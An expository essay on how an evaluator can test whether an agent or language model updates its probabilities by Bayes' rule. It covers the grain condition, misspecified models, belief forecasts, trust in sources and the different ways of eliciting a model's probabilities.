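Dominiak and colleagues conclude that Bayes' rule constrains nothing here unless the analyst also restricts how a statement's content relates to the circumstances in which people make it. They develop a different theory of updating for cases where the agent has no idea how her information came about. In a test of Bayes' rule, the same restriction is an assumption about the agent's model, which the evaluator has to defend separately.

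A narrower assumption can restore some testable content. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) considers a patient who gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C a probability of 1/4 each. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, which he didn't know, and that the tests rule one of them out. The patient hadn't assigned this evidence a probability, so the usual form of Bayes' rule doesn't apply. Piermont's rule lets him split C's probability between the two variants however he likes and then condition as usual. If he splits it evenly, he ends with 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C.

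Other splits give different probabilities, but A always stays twice as probable as B, and neither becomes less probable. An evaluator could therefore fault a patient who concluded that A and B were equally likely, but only if both agree that the news removes part of C and does nothing else. If the patient thought doctors were more likely to phone about variants of C when the patient has B, the ratio of A to B could also change. Piermont finds that almost nothing is left to test when the evidence is unrelated to anything the agent had foreseen, meaning that it fully contains none of the events the agent could previously describe. The agent's new beliefs may then be anything, except that events that had zero probability must still have zero.

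### Zeros and tails

Agent E breaks this last rule by going from 0 to 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero stays zero, and no model of the signals can account for the change. The bound also fails for every c, because c × 0 is less than 0.1.

E fails only if its zero is exact. If it started at 0.004 and rounded its answer to the nearest percentage point, a c of 25 would be enough. An evaluator who sees a language model write "0%" and later "10%" would have to rule out rounding before concluding that it had broken Bayes' rule. Token probabilities will rarely be exactly zero either, because standard language models compute them with a function that gives every token a probability above zero, apart from limits on numerical precision.

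The grain condition also has testable content when the agent is asked about a quantity with no upper or lower limit. Molavi notes that the condition then rules out posteriors with heavier tails than the prior, meaning posteriors that give extreme values too much probability relative to the prior.

Suppose an agent's prior for some quantity is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that after every signal she reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The ratio of her new probability density to her old one at a value x is

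exp(x²/4) ÷ √2

This ratio is about 0.7 at x = 0, 1.9 at x = 2, 39 at x = 4 and 5,700 at x = 6. It grows without limit, so no c is large enough, and this agent can't be a Bayesian under any model of the signals. If she instead starts with variance 2 and goes to variance 1 after every signal, the ratio never exceeds 1.42, so she could be a Bayesian whose model also allowed for a signal that would have made her less sure.

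The extra requirement in Molavi's 2024 version also matters in the tails. An agent with the same prior of variance 1 might take every signal to be an exact measurement, and so become certain of whatever number she sees. If the signals really come from a normal distribution with variance 2, the average of her posteriors has variance 2 and breaks the bound, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly to her model. Signals near 6 turn up about 5,700 times as often as she expects, and this ratio grows without limit for signals further out. The 2024 version does not count her as Bayesian, because she gives some signals too little probability. The problem can't arise if the number of possible signals is finite.

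An evaluator will rarely be able to use the test on tails, because it requires the agent to report a whole distribution over an unlimited range. If she asks for the probability that a temperature falls below 0°C, between 0°C and 10°C, and so on, her question has only finitely many answers. If the quantity has natural limits, as a percentage does, Molavi finds "essentially no restrictions" on the posterior as long as the prior rules out no part of the range.

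### Not the same as a grain of truth

The grain condition is easy to confuse with a "grain of truth", a term that economists and AI researchers use to describe some priors. The term goes back to work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on learning in repeated games. As *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains, a prior with a grain of truth gives the true environment positive probability, and an agent with such a prior who keeps to the same policy will eventually make predictions that match what happens.

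Whether an agent has a grain of truth depends on how its prior relates to the world, whereas the grain condition concerns only how its prior relates to its own later beliefs. D satisfies the grain condition, but the model under which it counts as Bayesian gives zero probability to the process that actually generates its signals. D therefore has no grain of truth and no guarantee of ever predicting its signals well. E fails the grain condition, but it has a grain of truth if the claim it was asked about is false, because it then began with all its probability on the correct answer.

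### What this means for yes/no questions put to an AI system

If a language model first answers a yes/no question with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the grain condition holds whatever probability it gives after seeing the evidence. No collection of such answers can refute claim 1, that the outputs fit Bayes' rule under *some* model of the evidence. This holds even if the system moves to 0.9 after everything it reads, treats every confirmation as a refutation, or picks its posterior with a random number generator. The last case is included because Molavi allows the random number to count as part of the signal.

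Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help. An evaluator can put the same question to the same language model in as many fresh conversations as she likes, which brings her closer than most experimenters to Molavi's favourable conditions. But even if she learned the distribution of the model's posteriors almost exactly, she still couldn't rule out that it is a misspecified Bayesian.

The certification argument's exclusion premise is that a system which did not update by Bayes' rule would have failed the test. That premise is therefore false for a before-and-after check on yes/no questions if the evaluator places no restriction on the system's model of the evidence.

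Bayes plausibility excludes more, but a system can fail it because of how the evaluator chose her questions. If she tests agent A only on true claims, A sees the signal "true" 80% of the time, and its average posterior is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A has made no mistake. It fails Bayes plausibility because it rightly expected half of all claims to be false, and the test set contains no false claims. It passes the grain condition with a c of 1.36. An evaluator who sees a failure of Bayes plausibility should check the mix of true and false claims in her test set before blaming the updating rule or the model of the evidence.

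For the test to exclude anything, the evaluator has to narrow what the system may expect. Shmaya and Yariv suggest that generating the information during the experiment plausibly does this for human subjects. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may be a prompt that lists every possible signal and describes how one of them will be drawn. D fails under that description because the list has no third signal to account for its constant 0.9. With the list alone, however, the evaluator can fail D only by assuming that it accepted the list as complete, and D's probabilities for the claim do not show whether it did. Asking the system to forecast its own later beliefs, as Bohren and Hauser do in their theory, would further narrow what it may expect.

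## Extra observations that can separate a wrong model from a wrong updating rule

Agent D's answers could come from either a Bayesian who thought a retraction quite likely or an agent that moves to 0.9 whatever it reads. An evaluator can tell the two apart by asking the agent what it expects to believe later, asking it to predict the signals, or stating the likelihoods and varying them. Each design rules out some agents that pass the plain before-and-after check, but requires an extra assumption about the agent.

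### Forecasts of one's own beliefs

Bohren and Hauser divide an agent's handling of evidence into two parts. The *updating rule* gives the posterior she adopts after each signal. The *belief forecast* gives the probability she assigns, before any signal arrives, to ending up at each posterior. Either part can be wrong while the other is right. They cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) in which people learning from their own past behaviour updated without bias but underestimated how much they would learn.

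An evaluator who collects both the updating rule and the forecast can check whether any misspecified Bayesian could have produced them. Bohren and Hauser prove that one could have if and only if the forecast meets two conditions. It must average to the prior, which they call plausibility, and it must cover the same posteriors that the updating rule produces, which they call "no unexpected beliefs". Plausibility resembles Bayes plausibility, but it weights the posteriors by the agent's own expectations instead of the real frequencies, so an agent who is wrong about the frequencies can still pass.

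When both conditions hold, essentially one model fits. If each signal leads to a different posterior, the model is

believed likelihood of a signal given a state = forecast probability of the resulting posterior × that posterior's probability for the state ÷ prior probability of the state

Agent B goes from 0.5 to either 0.95 or 0.05. If B forecasts both outcomes equally often, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 0.95, so B must believe that the signal is "true" for 95% of true claims.

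D starts at 0.5 and always ends at 0.9. If it forecasts 0.9 with certainty, it isn't Bayesian, because a Bayesian's forecast of its final belief must average to its prior. To pass as the Bayesian who expected a retraction, D has to forecast a 4/9 chance of ending at 0. Bohren and Hauser would reject D even then because, unlike Molavi, they don't let a model include signals that never occur. Under either definition, the evaluator can tell from the forecast which of these two versions of D she has.

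Forecasts can also separate B from the agent that knows the signals are right 80% of the time but raises the likelihood ratio to the power 2.12, even though the two report the same beliefs after every series of signals. If the overreacting agent doesn't know that it overreacts, it forecasts that its belief will move to 0.8 or 0.2, but the belief moves to 0.95 or 0.05. It had given those values no chance, so its updating isn't Bayesian under any model of the signals.

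If the overreacting agent does know how it will update, it forecasts 0.95 and 0.05, just as B does, so the evaluator has to ask again after the first "true" to tell them apart. Both agents are then at 0.95 and know that another "true" would take them to 0.997 and a "false" back to 0.5. B expects another "true" with probability 0.905, so its expected next belief is 0.95. The overreacting agent expects one with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, so its expected next belief is only 0.883. It therefore expects its belief to fall, which a Bayesian never does, even with a wrong model.

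Some wrong models remain hard to detect from signals and beliefs alone. *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, calls a model *introspection-proof* if the agent expects every signal exactly as often as it occurs. Even unlimited data would not conflict with such an agent's model, and an analyst who observes only signals can't distinguish her from a Bayesian with the correct model. For one signal at a prior of 0.5, B meets this condition, as does an agent that moves only half as far as it should, to 0.65 or 0.35.

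An evaluator can detect the half-way agent by changing the prior. At a prior of 0.5, the agent behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the source says "true" for 65% of true claims and 35% of false ones. At 0.8, the corresponding figures are 74% and 44%, if the agent again expects each signal as often as it occurs. No single model of the source fits both cases. An agent that raises the likelihood ratio to a power passes this check, because its implied likelihood ratio is the same at every prior. The check also assumes that the agent's trust in a source doesn't depend on the claim's prior probability.

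An agent with a *naive-consistent* forecast expects to update correctly but updates incorrectly. Suppose there are four equally frequent signals, two of which should move a belief from 0.5 to 0.2 and two of which should move it to 0.8. The agent mistakes one of the 0.8 signals for a 0.2 signal, so it ends at 0.2 three times in four. If it naively forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 with equal probability, its forecast averages 0.5, which matches its current belief, and a misspecified model fits. If it knows how often it will really end at 0.2, its forecast averages 0.35 and no model fits. A more self-aware agent can therefore fail the test even though a naive agent with the same updating rule passes.

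Naive agents also pass more easily when signals come in many strengths, because a distorted posterior is then likely to match one the agent expected after some other signal. An evaluator who wants to catch a naive overreactor should therefore use only a few possible signals.

This assumes that the forecast is what the agent really expects. A language model that has learned from statistics textbooks might answer that its expected posterior equals its prior because that is the standard result, and then update in an unrelated way.

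### Predictions of the next outcome

In *Forecasts and Conditionally I.I.D. Models*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026) consider an agent who predicts an outcome, sees it, and predicts the next one, and who is never asked about a hidden state. They work out when such predictions could come from a Bayesian who believes that the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, like flips of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. Statisticians call such a process *conditionally i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed given the distribution).

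For two flips, two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- *Symmetry*: P(heads) × P(tails after heads) = P(tails) × P(heads after tails), so the agent thinks heads-then-tails exactly as likely as tails-then-heads.
- *Reinforcement*: seeing an outcome never makes the agent think it less likely next time.

Reinforcement holds because a variance can't be negative. The probability of two heads in a row is the average of the squared bias, which is at least the square of the average bias.

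| Forecaster | First flip heads | Heads after heads | Heads after tails | Symmetry | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1/2 | 19/36 | 17/36 | Pass | Pass |
| Gambler's fallacy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | Pass | Fail |
| Hot hand | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Pass | Pass |
| Always up | 1/2 | 9/10 | 9/10 | Fail | Fail |

The learner's numbers come from an example in Fudenberg and Lanzani. She gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/4 to each of two biased coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. The gambler's-fallacy forecaster thinks that heads is "due" after tails and tails is "due" after heads.

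The forecaster in the last row behaves like D, but we can't explain its behaviour, as we could D's, by supposing that it expected a third signal that never arrives. An agent that predicts the signals themselves states in its first prediction how often it expects each one, and this forecaster gave heads and tails a total probability of 1. With two outcomes, symmetry means that the later predictions, weighted by the first one, average to the first one.

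Failing reinforcement or symmetry rules out only Bayesian learning about a stable process of independent draws. Someone who draws twice from two red and two black cards without putting the first card back should lower her probability of red from 1/2 to 1/3 after drawing a red one. This correct update fails reinforcement. A Bayesian who thinks she may have misread the first flip can also fail symmetry. In a case adapted from Fudenberg and Lanzani, she thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 1/5 or 3/4 and that she misreads one flip in ten. The two sides of the symmetry condition are then 0.190 and 0.188, so an evaluator would need very precise answers to detect the failure.

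Passing the test doesn't rule out much either. The hot-hand forecaster may believe that each outcome tends to repeat, which is false of a coin, but her predictions for the first two flips are the same as those of someone who suspects a strongly biased coin. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that two predictions can never expose a belief of this kind. A third prediction can, because a learner who thinks the flips are independent considers only the counts and so predicts the same after heads-tails as after tails-heads. If the hot-hand forecaster looks only at the latest flip, she gives heads a probability of 1/4 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

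More outcomes also make the test stricter. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, a voter predicts whether a politician's next policy will be left, centre or right, starting at 1/3 for each. Her probabilities for left, centre and right become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after a left policy, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after a centre policy, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 after a right policy. Both conditions hold, but no belief about a politician who chooses each policy with a fixed probability can produce these predictions. If such a politician chooses left with probability L and centre with probability C, then L² + C² is at least 2LC, so two left or two centre policies must together be at least as likely as one of each in either order. The voter gives the matching pairs a total probability of 8/30 and the mixed pairs 10/30.

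An evaluator who runs this test on a language model can state in the prompt that the same coin produces every flip, but she still has to assume that the model believes this.

### Stating the likelihoods and varying them

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study an agent who is told how a source works and then receives a signal from it. The experimenter changes the stated likelihoods from case to case. Noor and Yang phrase their conditions in terms of choices between bets, but for probabilities they come to roughly the following:

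- *Mixing*: if the agent doesn't know which of two sources sent a signal, her posterior lies between the posteriors she would have for each source.
- *Irrelevant details*: the relative probability of two states depends only on the likelihoods for those two states.
- *Homogeneity*: multiplying all the likelihoods of a signal by the same number leaves the posterior unchanged.
- *Consistency with the prior*: adding the same amount to all the likelihoods, which makes the signal less informative, moves the posterior towards the prior.

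Another condition, richness, requires the agent's beliefs to respond to what she is told. D fails this condition if it answers 0.9 whatever likelihoods the experimenter states. Noor and Yang prove that, for questions with at least four possible answers, an agent meets all five conditions if and only if she applies Bayes' rule to the stated likelihoods.

Their comparison of updating rules shows which condition each may break. The last row of the table comes from their own theorem about distrust.

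| Updating rule | Mixing | Irrelevant details | Homogeneity | Consistency with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule on the stated likelihoods | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Prior odds and likelihood ratio raised to powers | May fail | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Mixture of the prior and the Bayesian posterior | Holds | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Affine distortion of the Bayesian posterior | Holds | May fail | Holds | May fail |
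| Bayes' rule with limited trust in the source | Holds | Holds | May fail | Holds |

The employer's colleague, who squares the likelihood ratio, belongs in the second row. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects. Source X produces a clue with probability 0.8 if Ann is guilty and 0.2 if anyone else is. Source Y produces the same clue with probability 0.8 if Ben is guilty and 0.2 if anyone else is. A Bayesian who sees the clue gives Cal a 14.3% probability of guilt, whether the clue came from X, from Y or from one of the two chosen by a coin flip. The colleague breaks the mixing condition because she gives Cal 5.3% if she knows which source produced the clue, but 6.9% if she knows only that a coin flip chose the source.

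The example needs more than two suspects. On a yes/no question, the colleague passes all five conditions because the mixed source's likelihood ratio lies between those of the other two sources, and squaring the ratios keeps them in the same order. To detect a fault in the updating rule itself, an evaluator should therefore ask questions with more than two possible answers, although most before-and-after checks use only two.

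### An agent that doesn't trust the source

The rules in the table that depart from Bayes' rule all satisfy homogeneity, but a Bayesian agent can violate it. Noor and Yang illustrate this with text messages asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. An acquaintance does so with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so homogeneity requires the same posterior. But most people would suspect that the second message is a scam. Because a scammer asks for money whether or not anyone is in need, a Bayesian with this suspicion would treat the second message as weaker evidence of need, which violates homogeneity.

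Suppose the reader's prior for "in need" is 0.5, and she thinks that 1% of such senders are scammers. After a message from the family member, her posterior is 0.663, close to the 0.667 she would reach if she trusted the sender completely. After a message from the acquaintance, it is 0.502. Genuine requests from acquaintances are so rare that her trust in the sender drops from 99% to about 1.5%, and she learns almost nothing about need from the message.

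Noor and Yang show that if an agent meets all the conditions except homogeneity, her posteriors are those of a Bayesian who gives some weight to the stated source and the rest to one fixed alternative. They call the weight on the stated source her trust. Under a mild extra condition, the evaluator can work out both her trust and the alternative from her answers. Complete trust may be rare, since Noor and Yang report that 95% of subjects in an experiment by Hu (2026) behaved as though they weren't completely confident in what they were told about the source.

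A system might start at 0.5, be told that a witness who is right 80% of the time said "true", and answer 0.7. It may be weakening the evidence by raising the likelihood ratio of 4 to the power 0.61, or it may be giving a weight of 2/3 to the prompt's description of the witness and 1/3 to the possibility that the witness answers at random. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can describe another witness, who is usually silent but says "true" for 8% of true claims and 2% of false ones, so that the likelihood ratio is still 4. The system would answer 0.7 again under the first explanation and 0.55 under the second.

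The inference assumes that the agent's trust and her alternative theory of the source stay the same when the stated likelihoods change. Noor and Yang point out that this assumption can fail. A sender who wants the agent to believe a claim will always send whichever signal supports it, so if the experimenter swaps the signals' meanings, the agent's suspicions should change too. Trust may also depend on the description itself, since a source that claims to be right 99.9% of the time may seem less honest than one that claims 80%. The assumption is safer if the evaluator changes the likelihoods only slightly, and Noor and Yang's theorem needs only small changes.

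### Coarse beliefs

Some non-Bayesian rules leave a recognisable pattern. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) describes an agent that divides the range of possible probabilities into regions, each with one representative belief. After a signal, the agent adopts the representative belief of the region that contains the correct Bayesian posterior. An agent that rounds every answer to the nearest 10% does this, as does a juror who recognises only "innocent", "unsure" and "guilty".

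Jakobsen shows that three properties define coarse agents. The first is homogeneity. The second is that if two signals lead to the same belief, learning only that one of the two occurred also leads to that belief. The third is that if the evidence points exactly to a belief the agent is willing to hold, the agent adopts it. Under mild conditions, a coarse agent is fully Bayesian if the converse of any one of these properties also holds.

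The rule predicts that small changes in the evidence will usually leave the agent's answer unchanged but occasionally change it a lot. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and recognises only the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each covering a fifth of the range. When a source says "true", the agent answers 0.7 if the source is right 65%, 70% or 75% of the time, and 0.9 if it is right 85% of the time. The agent therefore overreacts at 65% and 85%, underreacts at 75%, and is exactly right at 70%. An agent that raises the likelihood ratio to a power greater than 1 would overreact at all four levels, and its answers would rise smoothly with the source's accuracy.

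Jakobsen therefore advises experimenters who find a non-Bayesian answer to test nearby signals and signals for which the subject's answer would be correct under Bayes' rule. In this example, the 70% source provides the second test, and a coarse agent should respond to it correctly. He also recommends covering a wide range of signals, because a typical coarse agent overreacts to some and underreacts to others. Noor and Yang list his rule among those that keep homogeneity but may break the other three conditions in the table, so an evaluator can tell coarse updating from distrust by rescaling the likelihoods.

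### Does the model have to be believable?

Economists disagree about how much an analyst may assume when defending an agent as Bayesian. Molavi asks only whether some model would make the agent a Bayesian, as do Shmaya and Yariv. Noor and Yang also want a plausible explanation of why the agent would hold that model, because otherwise an analyst can explain away any violation of Bayes' rule. Dominiak and colleagues replace Bayes' rule instead of restricting the model.

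D shows why a purely formal limit is unsatisfactory. Bohren and Hauser exclude signals that never occur, but they call this mainly a technical assumption, since a model may still be wrong by any amount about signals that occur very rarely. If a retraction really arrived once in a million cases and moved D's belief almost to 0, D would satisfy their conditions. No experiment of ordinary size could show whether such retractions exist. Noor and Yang quote Bohren and Hauser as calling the line between non-Bayesian updating and misspecification "fuzzy".

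But requiring plausibility makes the result depend on what the evaluator finds plausible. A language model has learned from text in which people lie, joke, exaggerate and set trick questions, so an expectation that looks bizarre in a laboratory might have been useful in training. Noor and Yang's own conditions require the alternative theory to stay fixed, but they don't require it to be plausible.

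Some model always fits the answers collected so far, so a more useful test is whether a model fitted to some of the agent's answers predicts the others. The retraction model makes predictions about answers from D that weren't used to build it. If D sees a retraction, it should go to 0, and if it accepts that retractions are impossible, it should stay at 0.5 after either signal. An evaluator who shows D a retraction and gets 0.9 again can discard that model. D's defender could propose a different missing signal, but the evaluator can then test that one too. A defender who needs a new model after every test is no longer explaining D's behaviour.

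### Using copies of the same system

These theorems assume data that people can rarely supply. Jakobsen's updating rule lists the agent's posterior after every conceivable signal, and Fudenberg and Lanzani need the agent's second prediction both after heads and after tails. A person sees only one signal from a given starting point. An experimenter can ask her to imagine another, or ask someone who saw a different one, but that person probably has a different prior.

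Fresh conversations with one fixed version of a language model remove this difficulty, because the evaluator can start them all with the same text and continue each with a different signal. If asking one question might influence the answer to another, she can also ask them in separate conversations. For example, a person who has just forecast that her probability will end up at 0.8 may later report 0.8 to be consistent. With a model, the evaluator can avoid this by asking for the forecast in one conversation and the later probability in another.

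Copies of the same program still give different answers when it picks its words partly at random. Bohren and Hauser's updating rule allows only one posterior after each signal, so an evaluator using their test should turn off the random choice if possible, or treat it as part of the signal and require the forecast to account for it.

Averaging the answers from different copies can also mislead. Plausibility still holds after averaging, because if every copy's forecast averages to its own prior, the pooled forecast averages to the pooled prior. Symmetry may fail, because it involves multiplying two answers together. Suppose half the copies always give heads a probability of 0.2, while the other half start at 0.5 and move to 0.75 after heads and 0.25 after tails. Each copy satisfies symmetry, but with the averaged answers the two sides of the symmetry equation are 0.184 and 0.146, when they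 should be equal. The evaluator can avoid this by letting a copy make its first prediction and then continuing that same conversation twice, once with heads and once with tails. She can then compare each pair of later predictions with the first prediction they came from.

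## Whether a model's reported probabilities are its beliefs

Agent B's move from 0.5 to 0.95 could come from a Bayesian that overrates the signal or from an agent that overreacts to it. B could also have updated perfectly, to 0.8, and then exaggerated its report. If B always reports its true odds raised to the power 2.12, its reports match those of the other two agents after every series of signals.

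The certification argument's belief premise is that the probabilities a system reports are its beliefs, which rules out this third possibility by assumption. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends partly on how the evaluator obtained the probabilities.

### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to write down a number, but the request can take several forms. In *BASIL*, a study of how models defer to their users' opinions, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked for a percentage once, asked for it several times, and asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares direct questions with prompts that request several estimates at once.

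An evaluator can also use token probabilities. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose asking whether a claim is true and adding up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, then doing the same for no. The model's credence is then

credence = P(yes answers) ÷ [P(yes answers) + P(no answers)]

Hofweber and colleagues calculate a model's credence in a claim by dividing the total probability of affirmative replies by the total probability of affirmative and negative replies, leaving out replies that are neither, such as refusals. If affirmative replies have a total probability of 0.5, negative ones 0.2 and refusals 0.3, the credence is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71. They distinguish credence, which is how strongly someone believes a claim, from a belief about a probability. For example, believing very firmly that Paris is in France is different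 from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. Their measure is meant to capture credence, whereas a written percentage looks more like a belief about a probability.

A third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. For one-word answers at the standard randomness setting, the frequencies approach the token probabilities. For longer answers, counting is easier than working with token probabilities, but estimating how often a rare answer occurs can take thousands of queries.

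The last method is to offer the model bets or other decisions and infer its beliefs from its choices. Economists pay human subjects so that honest answers earn them the most. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the payment and might not care about money if it could.

Different ways of measuring a model's probabilities can disagree even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a model knows that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and it writes "70%" when asked for the probability. When asked whether the next toss will be heads, it may say "yes" every time because that is the best guess. Its token probability for "yes" and the frequency of that answer would then both be close to 100%. It will also accept an even-odds bet on heads, from which the evaluator can infer only that its probability is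 above 50%.

### How far the methods disagree

The probabilities a model states can differ greatly from the distribution of its choices. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B either named one flight destination at a time or wrote out a whole distribution. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two resulting distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, was 0.64 at a low randomness setting and 0.61 at a higher one. When naming one destination at a time, the model repeatedly chose the same favourite, whereas the distribution it wrote at the low setting gave its top five destinations a combined probability of only 58%. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a similar gap for consumer choices, where the demand curve based on a model's stated probabilities differed markedly from the one based on its token probabilities when it chose.

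Researchers also disagree about whether written probabilities or token probabilities are better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found written confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Atwell and colleagues cite evidence that written probabilities are better calibrated, and use them for that reason.

Whether a model passes a test can depend on how its probabilities are measured. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a model answered correctly in all 30 of its attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. An evaluator who treated the answer frequencies as probabilities would conclude that the model gave every wrong answer a probability of zero and then raised some of them, which Bayes' rule forbids.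 If the same model had instead written "90%" at the start, Bayes' rule would have allowed the change. Thirty identical answers can't distinguish a probability of 1 from one slightly below it, and if the model always gives its best guess, they may be weak evidence of its confidence.

Decisions and written probabilities agree better, at least in strong models. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They fitted one hidden number to each case and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably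 improve the predictions. Written probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially in capable models.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. They ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations and check two conditions. First, the reported probability must capture all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for every patient in a group and recommends treating half of them. If 40% of those it would treat turn out to be ill, and only 20% of the others, its decisions reflect information that the number leaves out. Second, as the reported probability rises, the model must shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. In tests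 across four medical settings, the reports left out information that affected the decisions, but not much in the strongest models.

B would pass this test even if it exaggerated its probabilities. An agent that assigns an outcome a probability of 0.8 and is willing to act at that level makes the same decisions as one that assigns it 0.95 but needs more certainty before acting. The test can't distinguish the two because Yamin and colleagues make no assumptions about what the model wants. They regard such assumptions as hard to justify for a language model.

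The evaluator has to fix the stakes to catch the exaggeration, for example by telling B to act only if the probability is above 0.9. Smolin and Wilder gave instructions like this and found that weaker models' answers to different versions of a decision could reflect one underlying number without following the scale in the instructions. Attitudes to risk also complicate bets. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose whether to accept contracts that earned 1 for success and lost 1 for failure. Their choices were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success, but every model was risk-averse. A model that declines an even-odds bet may therefore still think it would probably win.

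### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets at odds set by the model's probabilities that guarantee it a loss. For example, a Dutch book exists against a model that gives a film a higher probability of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they found Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule of probability. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

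They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no common representation that persists across conversations. Noise may also contribute, since answering 60% to one wording of a question and 62% to another is enough for a Dutch book.

A before-and-after check tests different abilities depending on whether the model gives its prior and posterior in the same conversation or in separate ones. In a shared conversation, the model can see the prior it wrote and calculate a posterior from it, so the check measures how well it revises a stated probability. With fresh conversations, the check measures whether the two answers fit a single set of beliefs. The first test is more relevant to a research assistant that works through a long series of results in one conversation, and the second to a system whose copies handle separate cases and are supposed to agree.

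It is also unclear whose beliefs the reported probabilities would be. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, split the conversation into several continuations, and asked for its belief in each. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it can be useful to distinguish a running instance's beliefs from the underlying model's. If so, a prior from one conversation and a posterior from another may belong to different believers.

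### What would make the number a belief

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. Someone who isn't a chef makes no mistake by imagining that she is one, but she does if she believes it. By this standard, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world, because a false picture would suit its purpose better if it predicted the text better. Further training that rewards truthful answers could give the model's internal states a new standard and so make them beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only what the raters think is true. They also limit their measure of credence to models that can't lie, since a lying model's answers go against its beliefs.

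Herrmann and Levinstein think that sceptics put too much weight on the training objective. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and people still track the truth because it helps. A model might likewise track truth as a means to predicting text. They propose four conditions for a belief-like internal state, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
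- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and the probability axioms, and rewording a claim doesn't change it.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

They doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, so they would look for those beliefs in its internal states. Yamin and colleagues describe their own test as a way to apply the "use" condition from outside the model.

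If a system needs roughly coherent probabilities to have beliefs at all, an evaluator who finds severe incoherence may have found a system with no beliefs to certify. She can't conclude that the system has beliefs that break the rules of probability.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that this problem is built into systems that choose likely text. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are.

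| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Suppose a model is unsure which of three hypotheses is right, and each gives coherent probabilities. If the model always writes its likeliest answer, it gives A 30%, B 40% and "A or B" only 30%, although "A or B" can't be less likely than B. This happens because the figures for A and B come from the first hypothesis, while the other two agree on 30% for "A or B" and together outweigh the first. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities is worse, because the model then contradicts itself from one answer to the next. A person with the same uncertainty would take the weighted average of the three hypotheses,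 which is coherent.

An evaluator can calculate that average by asking many times or by reading the token probabilities of the possible numbers, and in this example the averages would be coherent. But a belief should also guide action, and the model may never act on an average that the evaluator calculated. Goldstein accepts that the problem can disappear within one conversation, where a strong model that has already written 30% and 40% can give the 70% that coherence requires. In that case, he suggests, each conversation may create a separate agent. He rejects the idea that token probabilities or internal states could be the model's real beliefs. He argues that beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, and that in a language model the probabilities produce the output without any desire being involved.

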